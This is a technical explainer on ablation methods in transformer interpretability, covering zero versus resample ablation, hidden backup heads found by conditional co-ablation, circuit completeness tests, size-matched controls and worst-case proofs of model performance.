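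The 4.5% is a share of the change in one downstream neuron's contribution. It is the largest value Ahmad and colleagues found when they checked one neuron in each of three models, using 50 prompt pairs per model. Their measure compares two runs with the core at the same dose, so the boost to the rest of the logit cancels out. With a ratio of 1.02, rescaling adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but changes the contribution of a neuron at −2.9 by only about −0.06. A measure that includes the whole logit could therefore show a large effect where theirs shows almost none, even in the same model under the same ablation.

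The interventions also differ. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with a value from unrelated text, which usually reduces the norm of the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues moved the core towards and past its value on the partner prompt, which sometimes increased the norm. They say their check does not transfer to ablations that delete a component.

The 4.5% figure is therefore no reason to ignore rescaling after zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or freezing the scale factor at its value before ablation. A researcher can also run the zero ablation twice, once with the final scale factor free to change and once with it frozen. The difference between the two resulting logits is the effect of rescaling.

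## Finding the backups that single ablations miss

Zeroing one component at a time can make every part of a mechanism look unnecessary. This happens when two heads do the same job and the model needs only one of them.

Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. A later neuron reads both heads and adds 3 to the logit difference if at least one of them outputs 1, and nothing else contributes to the logit difference.

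| Run | A | B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean, A zeroed | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean, B zeroed | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Clean, both zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, clean A patched in | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Corrupted, clean B patched in | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Zeroing either head alone doesn't change the answer, but zeroing both removes it, and restoring either one in the corrupted run brings it back. Comparing direct and total effects doesn't reveal this redundancy. Each head's total effect is 0, and its direct effect is also 0 because it acts only through the neuron, so the comparison shows no self-repair.

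Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an OR gate and contrast it with an AND gate, where the neuron needs both heads. In an AND gate, zeroing either head loses all 3, but restoring only one recovers nothing. Researchers will miss the heads in an OR gate if they only ablate, and those in an AND gate if they only restore.

GPT-2 small has a milder form of this redundancy on the indirect-object task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zeroed the three name-mover heads and the eight heads known to back them up. The intact model's logit difference on their prompts was 2.57.

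| Heads zeroed | Sum of the drops from zeroing each alone | Drop from zeroing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Zeroing all eleven together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of the damage from zeroing each alone. For random sets of the same size, the joint damage was roughly the sum of the individual damages. With all eleven zeroed, about half of the logit difference remained, so other components must also support the answer.

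Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, may also have backups. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablated five induction heads, then the rest of a larger group identified from the model's weights, then the whole group. The first two effects did not add up to the third, which the paper interprets as redundancy. Rushing and Nanda had informally observed no compensation for induction heads, but a test that removes only a few heads can miss backups elsewhere in the group.

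### Why patching and ablation can disagree

A component can be sufficient under patching but unnecessary under ablation even without an OR gate. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that patching and ablation measure different quantities even when components simply add to a score.

Take two matched prompts whose scores should have opposite signs. Let a component output α(donor) on one and α(receiver) on the other, and let β be the change in score per unit of output. Then, on the receiver prompt:

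- patching in the donor's value changes the score by β(α(donor) − α(receiver));
- ablating the component changes the score by −βα(receiver).

The effect of patching thus depends on how much the component's output differs between the prompts, while the effect of zero ablation depends on how far its output on one prompt is from zero. Neither effect bounds the other. In the Rome-and-Paris toy model, if the component outputs 2 on the Colosseum prompt and −2 on the Louvre prompt, patching the Louvre value into the Colosseum run lowers the score by 4 and zeroing lowers it by 2. If the outputs are 10 and 6, patching still lowers the score by 4, but zeroing lowers it by 10.

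Khemais also constructs cases where every patch changes the answer and no single ablation does. In the three-head case, each head outputs 1 on the Colosseum prompt and −0.5 on the Louvre prompt, and the rest of the model adds 0.5. The Louvre score is −1, so the model answers Paris. Patching in the Colosseum value of any one head raises the score to 0.5, which changes the answer to Rome. Zeroing any one head raises it only to −0.5, so the answer stays Paris.

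No later component compensates in this example. Zeroing each head changes the logit difference by 0.5, so a researcher can see every head's contribution by recording the logit difference, but not by recording only the answer. In the OR gate, even the logit difference stays the same.

The theorem assumes that each component adds to the residual stream along fixed directions, that deleting one component leaves the others unchanged, and that the final score is a linear function of the stream. The second assumption fails in real transformers whenever a later layer uses an ablated head's output. Khemais derives a correction for this, but only for a head and the MLP in the same layer.

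The tests used small transformers trained on artificial recall tasks. In one test, patching the output of the first MLP layer changed the answer on 85% of 20 test pairs, but ablating the directions that carried the difference still left 57% of answers correct. Across 39 combinations of ablated components in five other networks, the theory's predictions became less accurate as the interactions it ignores grew larger (rank correlation −0.83). These results show that patching and ablation can disagree, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in a large language model.

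### Conditional co-ablation

Researchers who prune networks have long partly addressed hidden redundancy by remeasuring the remaining components after each removal, in case their importance has changed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes a study that did this on a translation model with 48 heads. Only 17 heads caused a substantial drop in performance when removed alone, and the researchers pruned those with the smallest effects.

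Conditional co-ablation applies the same idea to a chosen set of heads, called the primary set. For the name movers in GPT-2 small, it works like this:

1. Run the intact model on 96 prompts and record the logits at the position of the answer.
2. Zero each of the other 141 heads alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Zero the three name movers together and record the new logits.
4. Keep the name movers zeroed, zero each of the other heads in turn, and measure the change from the logits in step 3.
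5. Subtract each head's effect in step 2 from its effect in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

If z₀ is the vector of intact logits, z_u the logits without head u, and z_S the logits without the primary set S, the score is

growth(u) = E(z_S − z_{S and u}) − E(z₀ − z_u)

E measures the size of a change in the logits over the whole vocabulary. It is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Shifting all the logits equally doesn't affect E, and the researcher can compute it without knowing the right answer.

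In the two-head example, ablating B has no effect while A is present but a large effect once A is gone, so B's growth is large. Ablating an unused head has no effect in either case. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an unused head, so no score built from those three measurements can always distinguish the two.

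Each ranking's AUC is the chance that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Single ablations scored 0.60 and the conditional method 0.94. On average, about 53 of the 133 non-backup heads ranked above a backup under single ablation, compared with about 8 under the conditional method. The conditional method's top 20 heads included six of the eight backups, and the single-ablation top 20 included none.

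The replacement value mattered here too:

| Replacement | AUC, single ablation | AUC, conditional method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Resampled | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random noise with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |

Zero was the worst choice for finding backups by either method, though the choice made much less difference to the conditional one.

Several controls support the result. Ranking heads only by their effect in step 4, without the subtraction, gave an AUC of 0.76, because the list then included heads that had mattered all along. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. With these as the primary set, the AUC was about 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right heads. Freezing the model's normalisation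 raised the AUC to 0.98, which rules out rescaling as the source of the signal.

However, the benchmark favours the conditional method, because Wang and colleagues found the eight backups in a similar way, by searching again after ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without ablating anything, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of which are among the original eight. On this list, the conditional method scored 0.98 and single ablation scored 0.44.

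Real backups are also easier to detect than the proof might suggest. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers, without any ablation, scored 0.93 on the original list. The backups are already partly active in the intact model, where together they add 0.57 to the logit difference, compared with 1.68 after the name movers are removed.

The evidence from other models is weaker because nobody has labelled their backups. Gong and colleagues took four induction heads as the primary set in eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, then removed ten more heads chosen by each method. In all eight models, removing the heads chosen by the conditional method did more damage than removing random ones, from 1.9 to 22 times as much. But in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads chosen by single ablation did even more damage. In 12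 tests on GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues also compared each head's growth score with the amount of repair it carried. The correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12.

### Testing whether a circuit is complete

A circuit that contains only one head of an OR gate can perform exactly like the whole model. Wang and colleagues devised the completeness test to expose such circuits. The researcher removes the same components from the circuit and from the whole model, then compares what is left. For a circuit C, a model M and a set K of components from the circuit, the incompleteness is

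| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

where F is the average logit difference. The result should be small for every possible K. In the two-head example, a circuit with A and the neuron scores 3, the same as the model. Removing A lowers the circuit to 0 but leaves the model at 3, so the incompleteness is 3 and the circuit fails.

The circuit for the indirect-object task has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million subsets even ignoring token positions. Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They removed random subsets, then whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and found only small differences. Finally, they built subsets one component at a time, always choosing the one that increased the incompleteness most. These subsets had an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference.

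Random subsets and whole classes of heads were enough to reveal failures in Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit, which lacks the backups. But the step-by-step search found similarly large failures in both that circuit and the one with the backups. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues usually could not interpret them.

Gong and colleagues used a narrower version with K fixed as the name movers, and compared how much the circuit and the model each lost. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 with the eight known backups added, and 0.24 with the conditional method's top eight heads. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed reduced the gap to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones.

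### The cost of combinations and the problem of collapse

Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 ablations, and testing every set of three takes 487,344. Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs. Conditional co-ablation needs only 283 ablated runs over the prompts for GPT-2 small, and it took six minutes on one GPU for Llama-3.1-8B. It avoids the larger search by requiring the researcher to name the primary set in advance. Naming one correct name mover is enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full primary set lowers the AUC to 0.74.

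The method can also miss backups that back each other up. If heads A, B and C can each do the job alone, removing A still leaves B and C with no individual effect, so neither effect grows. Restoring clean outputs one head at a time in a corrupted run would find all three, with one run per head. However, that test can miss AND gates, where restoring one head has no effect without the others. Gong and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2025) that combines removal and restoration for this reason.

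Larger ablations also make a collapse harder to interpret. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument that zero and mean values both take a model too far from activations it could actually produce. Replacing eleven heads is more likely than replacing one to give later layers an unfamiliar combination of activations. In a second artificial task, Khemais found that some joint ablations caused a small model to give answers other than the two the theory allowed for, up to 47.5% of the time.

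Gong and colleagues tested whether they could identify backups by the amount of damage. They removed the name movers together with different sets of eight heads and used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much each removal changed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

| Heads removed with the name movers | Accuracy on the task | Change on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Known backups | 71.4% | 0.09 |
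| Conditional method's top eight | 77.9% | 0.14 |
| Its next eight | 55.2% | 0.86 |
| Top eight by a gradient-based method | 18.0% | 0.47 |

Removing the gradient-based set caused by far the largest collapse in task performance, although the set contained none of the known backups. It also disrupted performance on unrelated text about five times as much as removing the known backups did, so part of the collapse probably came from general damage to the model.

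Researchers can test suspected backups without zeroing more heads. They zero the name movers and freeze the suspected backups at their outputs from the intact run, so those heads can't respond to the loss. Freezing the known backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing the conditional method's top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. Freezing the gradient-based set lowered it the most, by 1.36. A large drop shows that the frozen heads help compensate for the loss, but not that they took over the name movers' function. Some may have opposed the answer in the intact run and would have opposed it less after the ablation if they hadn't been frozen.

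## Testing whether zero is the most damaging value

A researcher can refute the claim that zero is the most damaging value for a component by finding one replacement value that does more damage. Confirming the claim is much harder, because the researcher must decide which values to allow and then show that none of them does more damage than zero. A natural choice is to allow only values that the component takes on real inputs.

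### Comparing zero with values from other inputs

Resample ablation is the test that takes the least compute. If it does more damage than zeroing on the same inputs with the same loss, zero is not the most damaging value. If it does less, some of the sampled values may still be worse than zero, because the result is an average over all of them. Holding the component at each sampled value in turn, over all the inputs, would show whether any are worse.

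Counterfactual values are a weaker test of whether zero is the most damaging constant, because they change with the prompt. If they do more damage than zero, then zero isn't the worst value on at least one prompt, but there may be no single constant that does as much damage as they do.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues compared zeros with values from corrupted inputs in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced a circuit-finding algorithm called ACDC. The algorithm works backwards from the model's output:

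1. Pick a component and one of the connections that feed into it.
2. Replace what the connection carries with its value on a corrupted input, or with zeros.
3. Measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact model's output and the new one.
4. If the divergence rose by less than a chosen threshold, leave the connection ablated. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for the other connections, moving towards the input. The connections that remain are the circuit.

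In one task, Conmy and colleagues studied how a two-layer model with no MLP layers continues repeated sequences. ACDC and two other methods all found circuits with generally lower loss when they used zeros instead of corrupted values. Conmy and colleagues thought zeros were likely to be more destructive, and they say it is unclear why the circuits did better. They suggest that the model contains components that work against the task, and that zeros disrupt these more than corrupted values do.

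This explanation is incomplete. The divergence measures distance from the intact model, whose output includes the effect of any harmful components. Disabling a harmful component therefore lowers the divergence only if doing so offsets the loss of something helpful. The researchers also saw the same pattern in control networks with shuffled weights, though shuffling should remove any harmful function that components learned in training. Another possibility is that the corrupted values caused more spoofing than zeros, as resampled values do in the first version of the toy model.

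*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts language models to languages with little training text, gives the harmful-components explanation some support. In one test, the researchers kept only a chosen set of attention heads and zeroed all the others. In the larger of two Llama models, keeping only a comparison set labelled "near-zero" preserved the most accuracy on several languages. But zeroing that set did much less damage than zeroing the heads identified as the circuit. The researchers conclude that a high score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy or the removal of heads that interfere with the task, but the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

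The ACDC result is also only indirect evidence that zero does the most damage, since the algorithm may ablate different connections under each replacement. Zeros also didn't generally help the algorithm recover circuits that researchers already knew. The scores below are areas under the curve of correctly recovered connections against false ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Corrupted values | Zeros |
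|---|---|---|
| Completing Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Comparing years | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Proportion of x's (compiled transformer) | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reversing a list (compiled transformer) | 0.200 | 1.000 |

Zeros did better only in the tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Miller and colleagues pointed out that zero ablation defines the reference circuit for the first of these, so the perfect score there isn't surprising. On the documentation task, ACDC found a circuit of 177 connections with a divergence of 3.35 when it used zeros, and one of 98 connections with a divergence of 0.67 when it used corrupted values at the same threshold.

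In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the damage also depended on what the researchers zeroed. Zeroing individual connections left the larger models with almost no accuracy, but zeroing source components left 35–90%. Researchers therefore have to repeat the comparison between zero and other values for each model, task and kind of component.

### Comparing zero with random changes of the same size

Zero ablation may do more damage than another method simply because it changes the residual stream more. Let μ be the component's mean output and V the average squared distance of its outputs from μ. The average squared size of the change is then

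- V for mean ablation;
- 2V for resample ablation, which takes the difference between two independent outputs;
- V + |μ|² for zero ablation.

Zeroing changes the activation more than resampling does, in mean squared terms, when |μ|² is greater than V. In both versions of the toy model, V is 4 and the mean squared change from resampling is 8. The change from zeroing is 4 in the first version, where μ is 0, and 68 in the second, where μ is 8. The losses follow the same order, with zeroing doing less damage than resampling in the first version and more in the second.

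The damage depends on the direction in which a replacement moves the activations, as well as how far it moves them. In a 2024 post, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions changed a language model's predictions more than replacing them with random points equally far from the originals.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, designed a control for the size and location of a change. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, another kind of layer for processing sequences. The researchers used mean ablation, so their results aren't direct evidence about zero, but the same control works for zero ablation:

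1. Ablate a block and record Δ, the replacement value minus the block's normal output. For zero ablation, Δ is the output with its sign reversed.
2. Run the model again with the block intact, but add a shuffled version of Δ to its output. Shuffling puts the numbers in a different order, so the change has the same length but no longer matches what the block computed.
3. Repeat with several shuffles and average the results.
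4. Subtract the accuracy under the real ablation from the accuracy under the control. A positive difference means that the real ablation did more damage.

Suppose a block outputs (3, 0). Zeroing it changes the stream by (−3, 0), and the shuffled control changes it by (0, −3). If later layers use only the first number, zeroing does damage and the control does none. If every change of length 3 disrupts later layers equally, both do the same damage, and the drop in performance is little evidence of what the block computed.

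Kousar and Zia ran this test on 50,000 images with ten shuffles per block. They compared MambaVision with two classifiers that use attention but no Mamba blocks. The table covers 12 blocks in each model, gives accuracy in percentage points, and counts only statistically significant differences.

| Model | Average drop from ablating one block | Blocks where the real ablation was worse | Blocks where the control was worse | Largest difference |
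|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 6 | 2 | 1.25 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 5 | 2 | 8.75 |

In MambaVision-T, the ablations and the controls did nearly the same damage. The largest drop from ablating a block was 1.13 points, and the control for that block caused a drop of 1.29. Ablation alone would rank this block as the most important in the model, but the control result suggests that the drop mainly reflects the model's sensitivity to changes at that point. At two other blocks, changes of about the same size relative to the residual stream caused drops of 0.58 and 0.08 points.

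This agreement is partly due to how little damage the ablations did, since a block whose ablation does only 0.1 points of damage can't differ much from its control. Kousar and Zia therefore also calculated the typical difference as a share of the typical damage. It was 0.20 in MambaVision-T, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small, so MambaVision-T resembles Swin-T on this measure.

In DeiT-Small's first layer, the control caused a drop of 10.1 points and mean ablation a drop of only 1.4, so mean ablation was far from the most damaging change of its size. This comparison calls for caution because shuffling can move large values into entries that are normally small, producing inputs that later layers may never have received in training. Kousar and Zia also reversed the signs of randomly chosen entries, which keeps each entry's magnitude the same. In MambaVision-T, this gave much the same results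 as shuffling.

If a control does more damage than zero, some change of the same size is worse than zeroing. This doesn't identify a worse constant, because the control adds to the block's own output, which depends on the input. If the control does less damage, zero could still be far from the worst value, because a few random shuffles test very few of the possible directions. Results from a single shuffle are also unreliable. For Swin-T's first block, the difference was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten.

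Zeroing random components is an easier control, but it doesn't match the size of the change. When Bair and colleagues zeroed five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the score on school maths problems fell by 6.0 points on average. This was much less than the drop from zeroing the five maths heads, but the maths heads may have had larger outputs.

Size-matched controls can also help with the joint ablations that researchers use to look for backups. Mean-ablating all six attention blocks in MambaVision-T caused a drop of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate drops. A control with a different shuffle for each block caused a drop of 4.2 points, and one with a shared shuffle for neighbouring blocks caused a drop of 7.8. The shared shuffle is the fairer comparison because it preserves the alignment between changes to neighbouring blocks, which often point in similar directions and add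 up. The size, location and alignment of the changes don't explain the remaining 12.8 points. The evidence was weaker for pairs of blocks. Kousar and Zia tested the four pairs with the most extra damage from joint removal, and the shared control reproduced nearly all of that extra damage in three of them.

### Searching for a worse value

A researcher can also search for damaging values directly. For a single neuron, trying a range of values and plotting the loss is enough. For a head, the researcher can record its outputs on a few hundred real inputs, fix the head's output at each of these in turn, and keep the most damaging one. They can then use gradient ascent from there to search for a worse value, which is the reverse of the search for the optimal constant. This search needs a limit on how far it can go, or it will reach absurdly large values. Finding a value worse than zero refutes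 the claim that zero does the most damage, but failing to find one doesn't confirm it, because the search can get stuck at a local maximum.

For some components, no search is needed. Suppose no later component reads the output, as with last-layer heads in Pythia, and the researcher freezes the final scale factor. The logits then change linearly with the replacement value. With the Kullback–Leibler loss from the toy model, this makes g convex, which means that the curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. If zero lies between two allowed values a and b, then

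g(0) ≤ max( g(a), g(b) )

So zero can do no more damage than the worse of the two values. The same holds for a whole head if zero is a weighted average of outputs the head produces. If the head's mean output is zero, resampling from its outputs must do at least as much damage on average as zeroing. The argument doesn't extend to earlier components, because later layers respond to them nonlinearly and g need not be convex.

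### Proving a limit on the damage

A proof can cover values that a search would miss. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, whose task is to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

The models solve the task by attending mostly to the largest number and copying it. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. A small term in the attention score depends on a number's position in the list, which doesn't affect the answer. When Gross and colleagues zeroed this term, average accuracy was 0.9993, compared with 0.9992 for the intact models. The term looks unimportant, but the experiment set it to only one value, zero.

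A proof that doesn't run the model on every list has to allow for what the unexplained parts might do on the lists it skips. Gross and colleagues describe this as pessimal ablation, which sets those parts to the values that make performance worst, out of all the values that possible inputs can produce. Checking every combination would take too long, so the proofs group inputs and use the worst case for each group.

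| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 0.349 | 2²¹ |

The names "cubic" and "sub-cubic" describe how the work grows with the number of possible tokens. The cubic proof treats the attention scores, the copying and the direct route around the attention head separately. It checks only lists with at most three distinct numbers and assumes the worst about their order, which takes about four million times fewer operations than running every list. The sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation and replace more of the exact calculation with worst-case limits.

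These figures are guaranteed minimums, not measured accuracies. The intact models answer about 99.9% of lists correctly, and no experiment lowered their accuracy to 0.702. The proofs also make worst-case assumptions about much more than the position term that Gross and colleagues zeroed, so the gap between 0.9993 and 0.702 doesn't measure the damage that this term alone could do.

A high guarantee rules out serious damage from everything the proof covers. The cubic proof, for example, limits the total loss to about 4.6 percentage points. But a low guarantee doesn't show that a very damaging value exists, because the proof may combine worst cases that no single input produces. Dropping one refinement from the sub-cubic proof halved its guarantee, even though the models hadn't changed.

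Small uncertainties can also add up and weaken a guarantee. Suppose the right answer leads by 1, and ten unexplained terms can each shift that lead by up to 0.2 in either direction. If their signs are random, the total shift is typically 0.6 or less, and the right answer usually stays ahead. Without information about how the signs are related, a proof has to allow for a shift of −2, which would reverse the answer. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of worst-case error as a key challenge for compact proofs. They could feasibly run every input only for lists of up to four items, so the method is far from practical for large language models.

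### Removing parts partially and in combination

Zeroing everything outside a circuit at once tests only one combination of values, which can hide parts that cancel each other out. Suppose the rest of a model gives the right answer a lead of 3, part A adds 5, and part B subtracts 5. The lead is then 3 whether A and B are both kept or both zeroed.

| Strength of A | Strength of B | Lead of the right answer |
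|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Zeroing both parts leaves the lead at 3, so they look unnecessary. But zeroing only A changes the answer. Similarly, zeroing only the last MLP layer of Gemma-7B did more damage than zeroing everything.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) therefore uses a stricter test. The method splits a model's weight matrices into thousands of simple subcomponents that approximately add up to the original weights. A second network predicts each subcomponent's importance at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). A subcomponent with importance c can be multiplied by any number from c to 1, and the model's output must stay nearly the same for every combination of these factors. In the example, both A and B would count as important.

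Requiring an explanation to hold even when the other components stay partly active, in any combination, also excludes worthless explanations. For each training input, someone could invent a separate component that reproduces the model's output on that input alone. Keeping the right component and zeroing all the others would give perfect results, although the components would reveal nothing about how the model works. This explanation fails the stricter requirement because the partly active components interfere with the output.

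Nobody can test every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues draw some factors at random and choose others by gradient ascent to make the output as different from the original as possible. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, the model needed 205 of about 10,000 active subcomponents at each token. The table gives the model's loss on held-out text without adversarial choices.

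| Treatment of the subcomponents | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All kept at full strength | 2.72 |
| Each scaled by a random allowed factor | 2.84 |
| Importance above 0 kept at full strength, the rest zeroed | 2.94 |
| Importance above 0.5 kept at full strength, the rest zeroed | 3.02 |

Zeroing all the unneeded subcomponents did more damage than scaling them at random, as expected if zero is the most damaging value. The adversarial results were very different. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the losses in the table, but giving every token in this model's vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most about 10.8. The search found combinations that made the model confidently wrong, even though it could only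 weaken subcomponents as far as their importance scores allowed.

A powerful enough search will find damage even in an explanation that most researchers would accept. Suppose 500 unused parts each add 0.01 to the output and another 500 each subtract 0.01, so their total effect is zero. If the search removes only the 500 that subtract, the output rises by 5. That shift comes from small, meaningless contributions that happen to have the same sign on one input.

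Bushnaq and colleagues limit how much the search can exploit noise on a single input by making it use the same underlying choices for every sequence in a batch. A combination tuned to the noise on one input is unlikely to work on many others, so the search has to find faults that recur across inputs. They say they don't know how much robustness an explanation needs. They suggest considering which ablations people will actually perform and on which inputs, and requiring the explanation to hold for nearly all of them.

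A researcher could test a circuit made of heads and MLP layers the same way. Besides zeroing everything outside the circuit, they could zero random subsets, scale some components to half strength, and then search across many prompts for a more damaging combination. Scaling by factors between 0 and 1 produces only values between zero and a component's normal output. In the Rome-and-Paris model with outputs of 2 and −2, it would never produce the value from the other prompt, which changes the answer when zeroing does not.
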